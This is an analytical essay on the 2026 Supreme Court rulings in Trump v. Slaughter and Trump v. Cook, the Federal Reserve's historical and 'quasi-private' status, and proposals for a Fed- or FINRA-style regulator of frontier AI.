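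This shows that the early Banks were much weaker than the Fed, but not that they had no monetary role. The Baltimore bank in the example would have felt the pressure whatever people called that role. A better objection is that Congress may not have planned it. According to Menand's Just Security essay on the 2026 decisions, *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule*, most historians who address the question think the First Bank's influence over money developed unexpectedly after 1791. If so, the founders did not knowingly set up an independent monetary authority.

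The Banks also had no regulatory power. The First Bank could demand coin from a state bank that ignored its wishes but could not fine it, whereas the Board can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. Menand therefore compares the early Banks to JPMorgan Chase, which also does business with the public, or to the Reserve Banks, which are the banking part of the Fed. He thinks the founding-era counterpart of the Board was the Treasury Secretary, who had a limited right to inspect the First Bank and served at the President's pleasure.

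The most serious difficulty is probably in the table's row on removal. The First Bank had no presidential appointees, and the Second Bank's charter let the President remove its five, so neither Bank had a presidential appointee who was protected from removal by the President. The two Banks are evidence that Congress can leave a public function to people the President does not appoint, which helps the Reserve Bank presidents more than the governors. Justice Clarence Thomas made a version of this argument in his dissent in Cook, where the majority relied on the same history.

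The end of the Second Bank is also evidence against a tradition of independence. Its charter let the Treasury Secretary withdraw the government's deposits as long as he reported his reasons to Congress. In 1833 President Andrew Jackson wanted the deposits withdrawn. When Treasury Secretary William Duane refused, Jackson dismissed him and replaced him with someone who agreed. The Bank's private directors kept their seats, but Jackson had badly damaged the Bank through his control of the Treasury.

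Some scholars prefer another precedent, the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt. Its five members included the Vice President and the Chief Justice, neither of whom the President could dismiss. Its purchases look more like open market operations than anything the First Bank did. But the purchases needed the President's approval, and they were meant to manage the debt, not to steer the economy.

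Menand has written both for and against continuity, but his positions conflict less than they first appear to. In 2022 he used the Banks to show that Congress may shield public functions from the President in general, which would help the labor board as much as the Fed. After Wilcox, he objected to using them to justify an exception for the Fed alone. In a 2026 article, he argued that a Court determined to give the President full control of other agencies had only one workable ground for sparing the Fed, respect for precedent (abstract reproduced in Ernst 2026, *Menand on the Unitary Executive and the Fed*).

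Eichengreen goes too far in the other direction in writing that there was "nothing quasi" about the early Banks' private status. The United States owned a fifth of the Second Bank and appointed a fifth of its directors, and the Supreme Court called it a public corporation. "Quasi-private" therefore describes the Second Bank rather well, though it does not describe the Board.

### The price of a private label

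The Court called the Fed "quasi-private" to protect it from the President, but the word may expose the Fed to a challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts giving public power to private bodies. Soon after the order, Domenic Powell, a lawyer not involved in the case, argued in *The Fed's Nondelegation Problem as a "Quasi-Private" Entity* that people harmed by the Fed's decisions could now invoke this doctrine.

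Arguing that the Fed is private enough to escape the President's control weakens its authority to punish banks. Suppose the Board fines a bank $10 million. If the Board is a public agency that enforces federal law, the President has a claim to control it. If it is private enough to escape that control, the bank can object that Congress has let a private body punish it.

#### What the precedents forbid

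The leading case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). A 1935 law allowed the largest coal producers and representatives of most miners to agree on maximum hours and minimum wages that bound every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies writing the rules could have interests opposed to those of competitors who had to obey them. Four years later, the Court accepted a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them.

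The dispute over Amtrak involved a body that was neither clearly public nor clearly private. A 2008 law had given Amtrak a part in writing performance standards for passenger trains, which affected the freight railroads that own most of the track. An appeals court struck the law down because it considered Amtrak private. In 2015 the Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the government had created Amtrak, controlled it and ran it for public benefit. The appeals court ruled against the law again in 2016, this time because Amtrak, even as a governmental body, had a conflict of interest in regulating its own competitors while trying to make a profit.

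Two justices wrote separate opinions in 2015 that matter for the Fed. Alito warned that government could escape accountability by passing off its operations as a private concern. Thomas proposed that a private body may not use a power at all if the Constitution gives that power to Congress, the President or the courts. In 2022 Alito, Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the Court to clarify the doctrine, and Domenic Powell thought the Fed might provide the occasion.

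The Court took up the doctrine five weeks after the Wilcox order, in FCC v. Consumers' Research (June 2025). The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service, and a private nonprofit company estimates how much the program needs each quarter. Challengers argued that the company was in effect setting a tax. The Court upheld the system 6 to 3, in an opinion by Kagan, because the company only advises and the commission decides.

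That test gives different results for different parts of the Fed.

| Activity | Private involvement | Who has the last word | Risk under the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rules and fines | None | The Board | Very low |
| Bank examinations by Reserve Banks | Reserve Bank staff do most of the work | The Board | Low |
| Decisions on payment accounts | The Reserve Bank decides | Unclear, because the Board's power over single cases is in dispute | Moderate |
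| FOMC votes when the governors are united | Five Reserve Bank presidents vote | The governors | Low |
| FOMC votes when the governors split | The presidents can decide the result | No one outside the committee | High, if the presidents count as private |

Domenic Powell worries most about the Board, but a court could resolve that concern quickly. The Board is governmental under any test the Supreme Court has used, and a single adjective in an interim order would not change that. A vote that the Reserve Bank presidents decide, as in June 1988, raises a harder problem because it cannot be described as advice.

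#### The best reply

Defenders of the FOMC can answer that, as Hemel pointed out, it does not give orders to private companies, whereas Congress let the coal producers order a competitor to pay higher wages. The presidents also lack the coal producers' conflict of interest, at least in its most obvious form, because the bankers on a Reserve Bank's board do not vote on its president and the dividend does not rise with profits.

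The history of the early Banks strengthens this reply. Twenty privately elected directors of the Second Bank helped manage the nation's currency, and the Supreme Court upheld the Bank twice. A court that accepts that history as a reason to keep politics out of monetary policy could hardly ignore it when someone objects to private participation in making that policy. Judge Greene reasoned similarly in the Melcher case in 1986, although he left open whether private people could have the decisive voice.

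The reply has limits. It does not apply to a Reserve Bank's refusal of a payment account, which can put a company out of business. People who hold dollars also have less choice than people who accepted the Second Bank's notes, because an FOMC decision affects the value of everyone's money and reaches borrowers who never trade with the Fed.

The reply also doesn't support protecting the governors from dismissal. It treats the Board as fully public and limits the private element to the Reserve Banks' part in monetary policy, but the Wilcox majority had used that element to explain why the President might not be free to dismiss governors. When the Court upheld the governors' protection in Cook a year later, it again relied on the history but did not use the word "quasi-private".

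## The 2026 rulings in Slaughter and Cook

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court explained why it treats the Fed differently, in two opinions by Chief Justice John Roberts. In Trump v. Slaughter, it held 6 to 3 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. In Trump v. Cook, it voted 5 to 4 to keep Lisa Cook on the Fed's Board of Governors while her lawsuit continues, and upheld the law that protects governors from removal without cause.

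| Justices | May Congress protect FTC members? | Should Lisa Cook stay in office for now? | May Congress protect Fed governors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Kavanaugh | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alito, Gorsuch | No | No | Did not decide |
| Barrett | No | No | Did not decide |
| Thomas | No | No | No |

The governors' protection is more secure than the 5 to 4 vote suggests, because only Justice Clarence Thomas rejected it. But three of the five justices who upheld it would have protected the FTC too. The other two, Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, were the only justices who voted for both the general rule and the exception for the Fed.

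### The rule in Slaughter

The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) arose from dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission. When President Trump took office in January 2025, the commission had three Democratic members and two Republicans. One Democrat soon resigned. In March Trump dismissed the other two, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law let him dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these.

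Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President, who cannot carry out the laws alone. The officers who help must therefore answer to the President, which they do only if the President can dismiss them. Roberts relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the First Congress over the Secretary of Foreign Affairs. The House deleted a clause making the secretary removable by the President, because it might have suggested that Congress was granting a power the President already had.

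Humphrey's Executor had avoided this reasoning by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replied that an agency uses executive power whenever it executes a mandate from Congress "against private parties", with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who in 1952 had called "quasi" a "smooth cover which we draw over our confusion". Reviving the Wilcox order's description of the Fed as "quasi-private" in an opinion issued the same day would have been awkward, although Roberts was not writing about that description.

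The FTC clearly met this test. It writes binding rules, such as those on the information companies must provide before a merger. It investigates businesses and judges some cases itself. It also sues in court, and won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

The Fed's Board of Governors also meets the test when it writes regulations for banks or fines them, so its members can keep their protection only if the Fed is an exception to the rule.

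#### What the Court left open

Roberts did not define the outer limits of executive power. He noted that some bodies created by Congress have no executive power, including the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and the florists' society that Hemel had mentioned in defending the Reserve Banks. He also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court.

The Fed came up as an example of a function that the government has traditionally handled outside the executive branch. Roberts wrote that earlier decisions did not necessarily cast doubt on the Fed "to the extent that it follows" the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part.

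Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the language in Slaughter was "exceptionally broad". She pointed out that the Court made no exception for laws that protect ordinary federal employees from arbitrary dismissal.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effects. Congress had given agencies like the FTC broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought the President could not control them. The agencies keep those powers after Slaughter, and the President can now direct how they use them.

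### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In August 2025 William Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. Cook had taken out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan in June 2021 and a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia two weeks later. Pulte said each agreement named the property as her main home for the following year. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a main home than on a second one.

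Less than half an hour after Pulte published the accusation, Trump posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he sent her a dismissal letter. No President had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. The loans dated from before Cook joined the Board in 2022. No court has decided whether the accusation is true, and the record did not contain the mortgage documents when the case reached the Supreme Court.

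A trial judge ordered the Fed to let Cook keep working, and an appeals court refused to block the order. The government then asked the Supreme Court for a stay, which would have removed Cook from office while the case continued. It did not dispute that Congress may protect Fed governors from removal, but argued that Trump had shown cause and that courts could not review his decision anyway.

#### Notice and a chance to respond

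The Court refused the stay on the narrow ground that Trump had not given Cook a proper chance to answer the accusation. It read the Federal Reserve Act as requiring that chance, although the Act does not mention a hearing. The Court had stated in 1901 and 1903 that an officer with a fixed term must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Roberts inferred that Congress had this rule in mind in 1913 when it gave governors a fixed term and allowed removal only for cause.

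A President need only give a governor some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. If a President sent a governor copies of the disputed documents, allowed two weeks for a written reply and read the reply before dismissing the governor, that would probably be enough. Any lawsuit would then be about whether the reason justified the dismissal.

Thomas objected that dozens of other laws expressly require a hearing before removal and this one does not. He also dismissed the 1901 and 1903 statements as asides because the officers in both cases had lost. Roberts answered that the officers lost because they had no fixed terms, and that this did not make the rule an aside. The government had weakened its position by accepting that the same rule protects officers whose statutes list specific grounds for removal.

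#### A substantial threshold for cause

The two sides had very different definitions of cause. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, unless it was merely a policy disagreement. Cook's lawyers argued that cause meant only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, which would have ruled out removing her over mortgages from before her appointment.

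Roberts rejected both definitions and required a "substantial threshold". A court should consider how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It should also ask whether the stated reason shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the President just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Presumably, a governor could be dismissed for taking a bribe from a bank but not for an unpaid parking ticket. The Court did not decide whether an allegedly false statement on a mortgage application meets the threshold.

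The Court decided that a judge may keep a governor in office while a lawsuit over the dismissal continues. Otherwise a President could dismiss a governor for a weak reason and remove a vote from the Board and the FOMC for years, even if the governor eventually won.

### The passage on the Constitution

Roberts did not need to address whether the governors' protection from removal was constitutional, because the government had accepted that it was. He did so because Thomas had argued in dissent that it was not.

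Roberts's answer takes up little more than a page. He wrote that the founders knew even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin a currency, so they kept the First Bank outside the President's control, and a later Congress did the same for the Second. The Fed is much more powerful than either, but Roberts did not think the law should leave central banking "trapped in amber". He focused instead on the principle the Fed shares with the early banks, that politics should not interfere with monetary policy.

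The Congressional Research Service reads this passage as a ruling that the governors' protection is constitutional. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) goes further and describes the Fed as one of the bodies that do not exercise executive power. That reading would make the two rulings easy to reconcile, but it does not match the opinion. Roberts did not write that the Fed lacks executive power, and Thomas complained that the majority never disputed that the Board exercises a great deal of it.

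The ruling came early in the case, on a question that neither side had briefed. A future Supreme Court reconsidering it could cite both facts to give it less weight. Lower courts will almost certainly follow it, because five justices joined the opinion in full and deliberately settled the question to avoid leaving the Fed's status in doubt.

The opinion's historical argument has some weak points. Roberts begins with the Bank of North America, which the Continental Congress created during the Revolutionary War after printing so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Private stockholders chose the bank's directors, which supports the idea that a government may want to give up control over money. But the bank was created before the Constitution, when there was no President for it to be independent of.

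Roberts also notes that the President could remove the five directors he appointed to the Second Bank. Two pages later, he says the directors of all three early banks did not serve at the President's pleasure. That is true of the private directors but not of those five, who most resembled today's governors.

### How much private ownership mattered

Private ownership appears in several parts of the Supreme Court's opinion in Cook, but it supports different conclusions in each.

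| Part of the opinion | Private element mentioned | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| History of the early banks | Directors answered to private stockholders | The United States has a tradition of independent central banking |
| Meaning of "cause" | Member banks own the Reserve Banks, whose representatives help set policy | A President needs a substantial reason to dismiss a governor |
| Constitutional ruling | None directly | Congress may protect governors from removal |

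In explaining what "cause" means, Roberts listed signs that Congress wanted to keep the Fed away from ordinary politics. Besides the two signs in the table, he cited the Fed's control over its own budget. He therefore used private ownership to help interpret a statute, which Congress could amend.

If Congress bought back the member banks' $40.9 billion of stock and had the Board appoint every Reserve Bank president, Roberts would lose two pieces of evidence that "cause" is a demanding standard. His constitutional argument would be unaffected, because a fully public Fed would still need protection from political pressure over interest rates. If Congress sold stock in the FTC to the companies the agency regulates, the President could presumably still dismiss its members under Slaughter, because the FTC would still enforce the law against private parties.

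Private ownership plays an indirect, historical role in the constitutional ruling. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the First Bank because he did not trust the government to run it. Roberts drew from that choice the broader principle that monetary policy should be free from political interference. He applied it to governors who work for a public agency, so the principle no longer depends on who owns the bank.

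Kavanaugh uses "quasi-private" in a separate opinion, but only when quoting the government's lawyer, who was repeating the Wilcox order. In her dissent in Slaughter, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether an agency would have to be "quasi-private" to qualify for a similar exception, but the majority did not answer.

### Footnote 6 and new powers

Protecting monetary policy does not obviously justify protecting everything else the Board does. Thomas listed some of its other powers, including limiting the fees on debit-card payments, banning individuals from working in banking, and fining banks up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules.

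Roberts addressed this in the opinion's sixth footnote. He wrote that the Court was upholding the Fed with its "existing enforcement authorities" but was not suggesting that Congress could give it "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy", meaning powers only distantly connected to monetary policy.

A power over the reserves that banks must hold against a new kind of deposit would be closely connected to monetary policy, unlike a power to punish airlines for misleading advertisements. A power to license companies that issue digital dollars would be harder to classify, because licensing would regulate private businesses but might also affect the money supply.

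Under the footnote, the date of a power matters as well as its subject. The Board's 2011 rule on debit-card fees rests on existing authority, so the Court's approval covers it. That approval would not cover an almost identical power over credit-card fees if Congress granted it in 2027. Bamzai and Nielson's simpler distinction, which protects monetary policy but not the regulation of private companies, would have put the Board's present structure in doubt.

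Footnote 6 does not forbid new powers or explain what would happen if Congress added one. A court could strike down the new power and keep the governors' protection from removal. Or it could follow the Supreme Court's usual practice in removal cases and strike down the protection while leaving the agency's powers in place. The same governors handle monetary policy and the Fed's other work, so that remedy would let the President dismiss them over interest rates too. Members of Congress who value the Fed's independence therefore have a good reason not to give it unrelated work.

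### Disagreement among the justices

Kavanaugh joined Roberts's opinion but wrote separately to explain why he would not leave the Fed's status open. After Slaughter, a President might have claimed the power to dismiss several governors at once, and even temporary uncertainty could have caused economic turmoil. This is a good argument for deciding quickly, but it does not show that the Constitution allows the exception. For that, Kavanaugh relied on the same history as Roberts.

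Thomas thought the history proved the opposite. The First and Second Banks were corporations that provided banking services, and neither could give orders to outsiders. The Board was a new kind of federal agency, and its supporters in 1913 did not claim to be continuing an American tradition. Paul Warburg, a German-born banker who helped design the System and later sat on the Board, admired Germany's central bank and thought the American system was backward. President Wilson then insisted on government control and refused to give the bankers seats on the Board.

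Roberts replied that the early banks had acted as a "great regulating wheel", a historian's phrase for their influence over state banks. That influence came from their ability to demand payment in coin, which any large creditor can do. Thomas is probably right that this was not executive power. He accused the majority of endorsing "a contradiction" by letting the Board use executive power independently of the President. Roberts's position depends on extending the principle behind the early banks to an institution that works quite differently.

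Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected mainly to the timing. The case was twenty-one days old when it reached the Court, which then kept it for more than nine months. Alito would have ruled in a short order in the fall of 2025, on only the two questions the trial judge had decided. He thought the judge had got both wrong, so he would have granted the stay. But he wrote that granting it would not have signaled any view on whether Congress may protect Fed governors.

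Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court had decided too much too soon. She saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She asked whether all the Board's existing powers are connected to monetary policy or the Court had simply let the Board keep them. She also asked whether history might justify exceptions for other agencies.

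Sotomayor raised a similar problem. She agreed that the founders had wanted to keep some government work out of politics, but saw no reason to limit that idea to monetary policy. If she and Barrett both find the boundary unclear, lawyers for other agencies will probably test it.

### The second attempt to remove Cook

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, called the ruling "cold comfort" because it was so close and rested on narrow procedural grounds, News From The States reported. The White House soon took advantage of the room the ruling left.

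The trial judge had barred the Fed from removing Cook on the grounds in Trump's letter. Barrett read this order as ruling out dismissal for mortgage fraud even after a full hearing, so she doubted that the President could try again. The majority read it as blocking only that particular dismissal, so he could try again if he followed the proper steps.

In October 2026 the White House set up a committee to investigate the accusation, according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). Cook's lawyers called it "demonstrably biased". Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) calls it a "committee of inquiry", a term that also appears in Roberts's opinion. As an example of a more formal procedure than the law requires, Roberts mentioned the "committee of inquiry" that President William Howard Taft convened to assess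 whether he had cause to dismiss two federal officials.

The White House moved the hearing from November 5 to December 14. On November 6, Cook and the Justice Department jointly asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit in the meantime. Cook was still voting on interest rates that fall.

On November 16 Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, wrote that she would not attend the White House hearing under the current rules. EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that he objected to having Kevin Hassett on the committee. Lowell said that Hassett, the White House economic adviser who had followed the search for a new Atlanta Fed president, had prejudged the case. Cook would consider appearing if the White House changed the committee's membership and gave her time to study the evidence. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House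 hearing without changes* reports that Lowell also argued she had "no legal obligation" to appear.

Refusing to attend carries some risk for Cook. The Supreme Court required only an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, possibly in writing, and did not mention a neutral panel. If Trump dismisses her again, the government will argue that she turned down her chance to respond. But evidence that the committee had made up its mind could help her on the separate question of whether the mortgages are the real reason for dismissing her or an excuse to appoint someone more congenial. Roberts wrote that judges should defer to the President on that question but need not be naive.

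### What the rulings mean for Reserve Bank presidents

Neither case was about the presidents of the Reserve Banks. No party briefed whether their appointments are valid, and the Court did not decide it. But lawyers could use parts of both opinions in a future case.

Defenders of the presidents' votes can cite footnote 6, where Roberts described the Court as upholding the Fed "as currently structured". That structure includes five Reserve Bank presidents on the FOMC, and Roberts had relied on their role in explaining why governors need strong protection. It would be odd to treat their votes as evidence of the Fed's independence and then hold those votes unlawful. Still, the footnote is about the Board's powers, and courts do not usually treat a general phrase as settling a question that nobody argued.

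The wording of the rule in Slaughter may help the presidents too. When the FOMC orders a purchase of Treasury bonds, it buys from willing sellers and does not enforce anything "against private parties". Hemel had argued before the ruling that this makes the committee different from a regulator, and a lawyer could now quote the Supreme Court to support that argument. But Roberts described such enforcement as one way of using executive power, not the only way, and he declined to define the limits of that power.

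His reasoning about the executive branch is less helpful to them. He relied on Hamilton's view that the President should appoint, or at least nominate, the officers who assist him. Reserve Bank presidents get their jobs from their Bank's directors and the Board. If a court decided that setting interest rates is executive power and that Cook protects only the governors, the Reserve Bank presidents would fit badly into the system Slaughter describes.

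Slaughter also weakens the Sinking Fund Commission as a historical precedent for the FOMC. The President could not dismiss two of the commission's members, the Vice President and the Chief Justice, from their main jobs, but Roberts answered that the President could still have removed them from the commission. A President might likewise claim the power to remove the head of the Cleveland Fed from the FOMC, ending that person's vote on interest rates but not their job in Cleveland. The claim would conflict with the principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy, so a court that followed Cook would probably reject it.

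#### Would a dismissed president get a hearing?

The ruling on notice could matter if the Board tried to dismiss a Reserve Bank president. Like governors, the presidents have fixed terms, and section 11(f) of the Federal Reserve Act mentions the "cause" of a removal. A president dismissed without warning could argue that the rule from 1901 applies to presidents too.

The argument works only if section 11(f) limits the Board's reasons for dismissing a president. Roberts explained that an officer who can be dismissed at will does not have a fixed term in the relevant sense, because the end date only limits how long the officer may stay. If the Board can dismiss a president for any reason, the five-year term does not create a right to a hearing.

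The drafting history also counts against a Reserve Bank president's claim to a hearing, because the Senate deleted the House's hearing requirement from section 11(f). The clause on governors has no such requirement either, but Roberts did not think this ruled out a hearing, because Congress sometimes spells out a rule that would apply anyway. A deliberate deletion is harder to explain that way.

If a court found that section 11(f) limits the Board, the ruling on temporary relief would matter because a judge could keep a dismissed Reserve Bank president in office during the lawsuit, as the trial judge did for Cook. If four governors dismissed all five voting presidents to win a vote on interest rates, the same five might still be at the next meeting.

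Any such protection could also be challenged. Sotomayor pointed out that only one of the Supreme Court's earlier exceptions to the President's removal power remains, an 1886 decision that let Congress protect inferior officers appointed by the head of a department. The Justice Department classifies the Reserve Bank presidents as such officers. According to Sotomayor, the government did not deny at the argument in Slaughter that the logic of its position "extends to inferior officers."

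## What an AI authority built like the Fed would look like

A month after the Supreme Court decided Slaughter, Thomas (2026) responded to the ruling in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Thomas argued that if the President can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, any federal AI regulator will be under political control. The paper therefore proposed an independent private body supervised by a federal agency.

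The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that brokerage firms must join and pay for. FINRA writes and enforces rules for those firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can add to the rules or delete them. Reserve Banks also do public work under a federal agency. But unlike Reserve Bank presidents, who vote alongside the Fed's governors, FINRA's leaders do not vote with the SEC's commissioners.

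### The plans of 2026

Interest in a "FINRA for AI" grew after the government intervened against two AI companies in June 2026. Export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

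That month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. (Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time.) Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed on July 14 with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing.

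| Plan | Funding | Board | Powers | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | A levy on companies that sell computing power | Mostly independent members, with the rest elected by AI developers | Binding rules, audits and tests that models must pass | An expanded federal AI testing center in the Commerce Department |
| Google | Industry | Independent and industry members | Safety standards, reviews of company procedures, oversight of audits | A federal agency |
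| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Reviews before release, voluntary at first | The federal government, with no agency named |
| Bessent | Unclear | Not public | Safety checks on models, details unclear | The SEC |

The plans differ most in how much they would require of developers. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described FARO's audits as voluntary in a summary of the company's paper (Walker 2026). Hassabis would have developers share models up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. His standards body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory and would test even models that developers use only internally.

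Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization circulated inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but Hess (2026) reported in late August that progress had stopped (*US still pinning down AI approach*).

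The companies then started on their own version. On September 15, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described it as a FINRA-style organization that the companies would set up themselves.

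On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord with four voluntary steps, including outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord left open the possibility of making the steps law later.

Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In early October, the FINRA model was still only an option, the companies' commitments were voluntary, and the President could remove Clayton and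 Bessent at will.

Critics of these arrangements differ over whether to worry more about the White House or the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers an independent standards board to a regulator that the White House controls. Graham Steele, the former Treasury official who called the Cook ruling "cold comfort", worries more about the companies. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

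### Three different jobs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. An AGI authority would be a federal body that builds, owns or licenses the most capable AI systems, and those three jobs are quite different.

An AI authority built like the Fed could set and enforce rules for AI companies, as the Board of Governors does for banks. This is the main job in all four plans, though they start from FINRA rather than the Fed. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), does borrow one part of the Fed's design. It would place government examiners at each large developer, like the standing teams that supervise the largest banks. Private auditors could help later, but only the government could impose penalties.

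A second job would be to own and run computing power, or even the models. The nearest equivalent at the Fed is the Reserve Banks' role in running payment systems and holding securities. The four plans hardly mention this, although Hassabis wants enough money for large-scale testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes a little further, recommending "strategic compute capacity" so that the government can evaluate and deploy frontier systems when national security requires it, though this is still much less than a national project to train them.

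The third job, deciding when a powerful system may be released, resembles an interest rate decision most closely. Officials would have to make a judgment under uncertainty, and both delay and haste could be costly. The proposals disagree sharply about who should have the final word:

| Proposal | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A federal agency, from its first day |
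| Hassabis | The standards body, once its tests become mandatory |
| OpenAI | No one at the testing center, which would evaluate models and recommend changes |
| ARI | Senior federal officials in an emergency, for 72 hours unless they ask a court for more time |

(Amodei's position comes from Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).)

Control over releases is probably the most tempting of these powers to abuse. A President who held it alone could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's. If the companies held it, they could approve their own models or hold back a newcomer's.

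### An illustration that copies the Fed

The design below is only an illustration. It gives all three jobs to one authority and copies the Fed part by part.

| Part of the Fed | Version for AI |
|---|---|
| Compulsory stock for member banks | Compulsory stock for large AI developers |
| A limited dividend | The ten-year Treasury yield, up to 6 percent |
| Twelve Reserve Banks | Five institutes, each specializing in one kind of danger |
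| Seven governors | Seven board members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate for fourteen years |
| The FOMC | A release committee of the seven board members and the five heads of the institutes |

#### Compulsory stock

The law would first have to define a large developer. ARI's blueprint covers companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Suppose five companies qualify and together spend $100 billion a year on computing. If each had to subscribe for stock worth 6 percent of its yearly computing spending and pay half at once, the authority would start with $3 billion.

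This money would give the authority some protection from a President who wanted to cut its funding through the federal budget, and a developer could not withdraw its stake after an unwelcome decision. The danger is that the authority would depend on the companies it judged. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the system in which companies paid for their own credit ratings, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Compulsory stock is less dangerous because a company could not take its business to a more lenient agency.

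But stock would not pay for much, and an AI authority would have nothing like the Fed's income from securities. If it invested $3 billion at an assumed Treasury yield of 4.25 percent, it would earn $127.5 million a year, all of which would go to the dividend. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 500 would cost about $500 million.

A levy of 0.5 percent on the five companies' computing would raise the $500 million. Thomas's version, which charges the providers of computing power, would spread the cost across all their customers and give any single developer less influence. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate, so neither the White House nor the industry could easily cut off the money. The levy would do most of what the stock was supposed to do, so the stock would mainly show who was a member.

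#### A capped return

A cap on dividends would matter more if the authority ran computers or models that made money. Without a cap, the developers that owned the stock would gain from every profitable decision, and their directors might push for more such decisions. With one, the extra profit could go to the Treasury.

The dividend cap does little about the companies' larger interests. A developer that spent $20 billion a year on computing would pay in $600 million and receive a dividend of $25.5 million. If it expected to earn $500 million a month from a new model, a thirty-day delay would cost it almost twenty times the dividend.

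The cap would also have little effect on a President's power. At most, it would make it harder for a President to justify taking over the authority by claiming that private investors were getting rich from public decisions.

#### Institutes with elected directors

Regional institutes make less sense for AI than for banking, because AI has only a handful of large developers. Each institute could instead cover one of the five kinds of danger listed in ARI's blueprint: biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and systems that escape human control. Every large developer would belong to all five institutes.

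Each institute would have nine directors, chosen the same way as a Reserve Bank's. The developers would elect six, and the board in Washington would appoint three. Three of the six elected directors would represent developers, and those three could not vote on who heads the institute. The board would have to approve the choice.

This would protect against a President who wanted to install loyal testers, because the White House would have no direct part in hiring them. Separate institutes would also make it harder to suppress a finding. One institute could run the test computers for all five, much as the New York Fed trades for all twelve Reserve Banks, so the authority would not have to rely on the companies' machines. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

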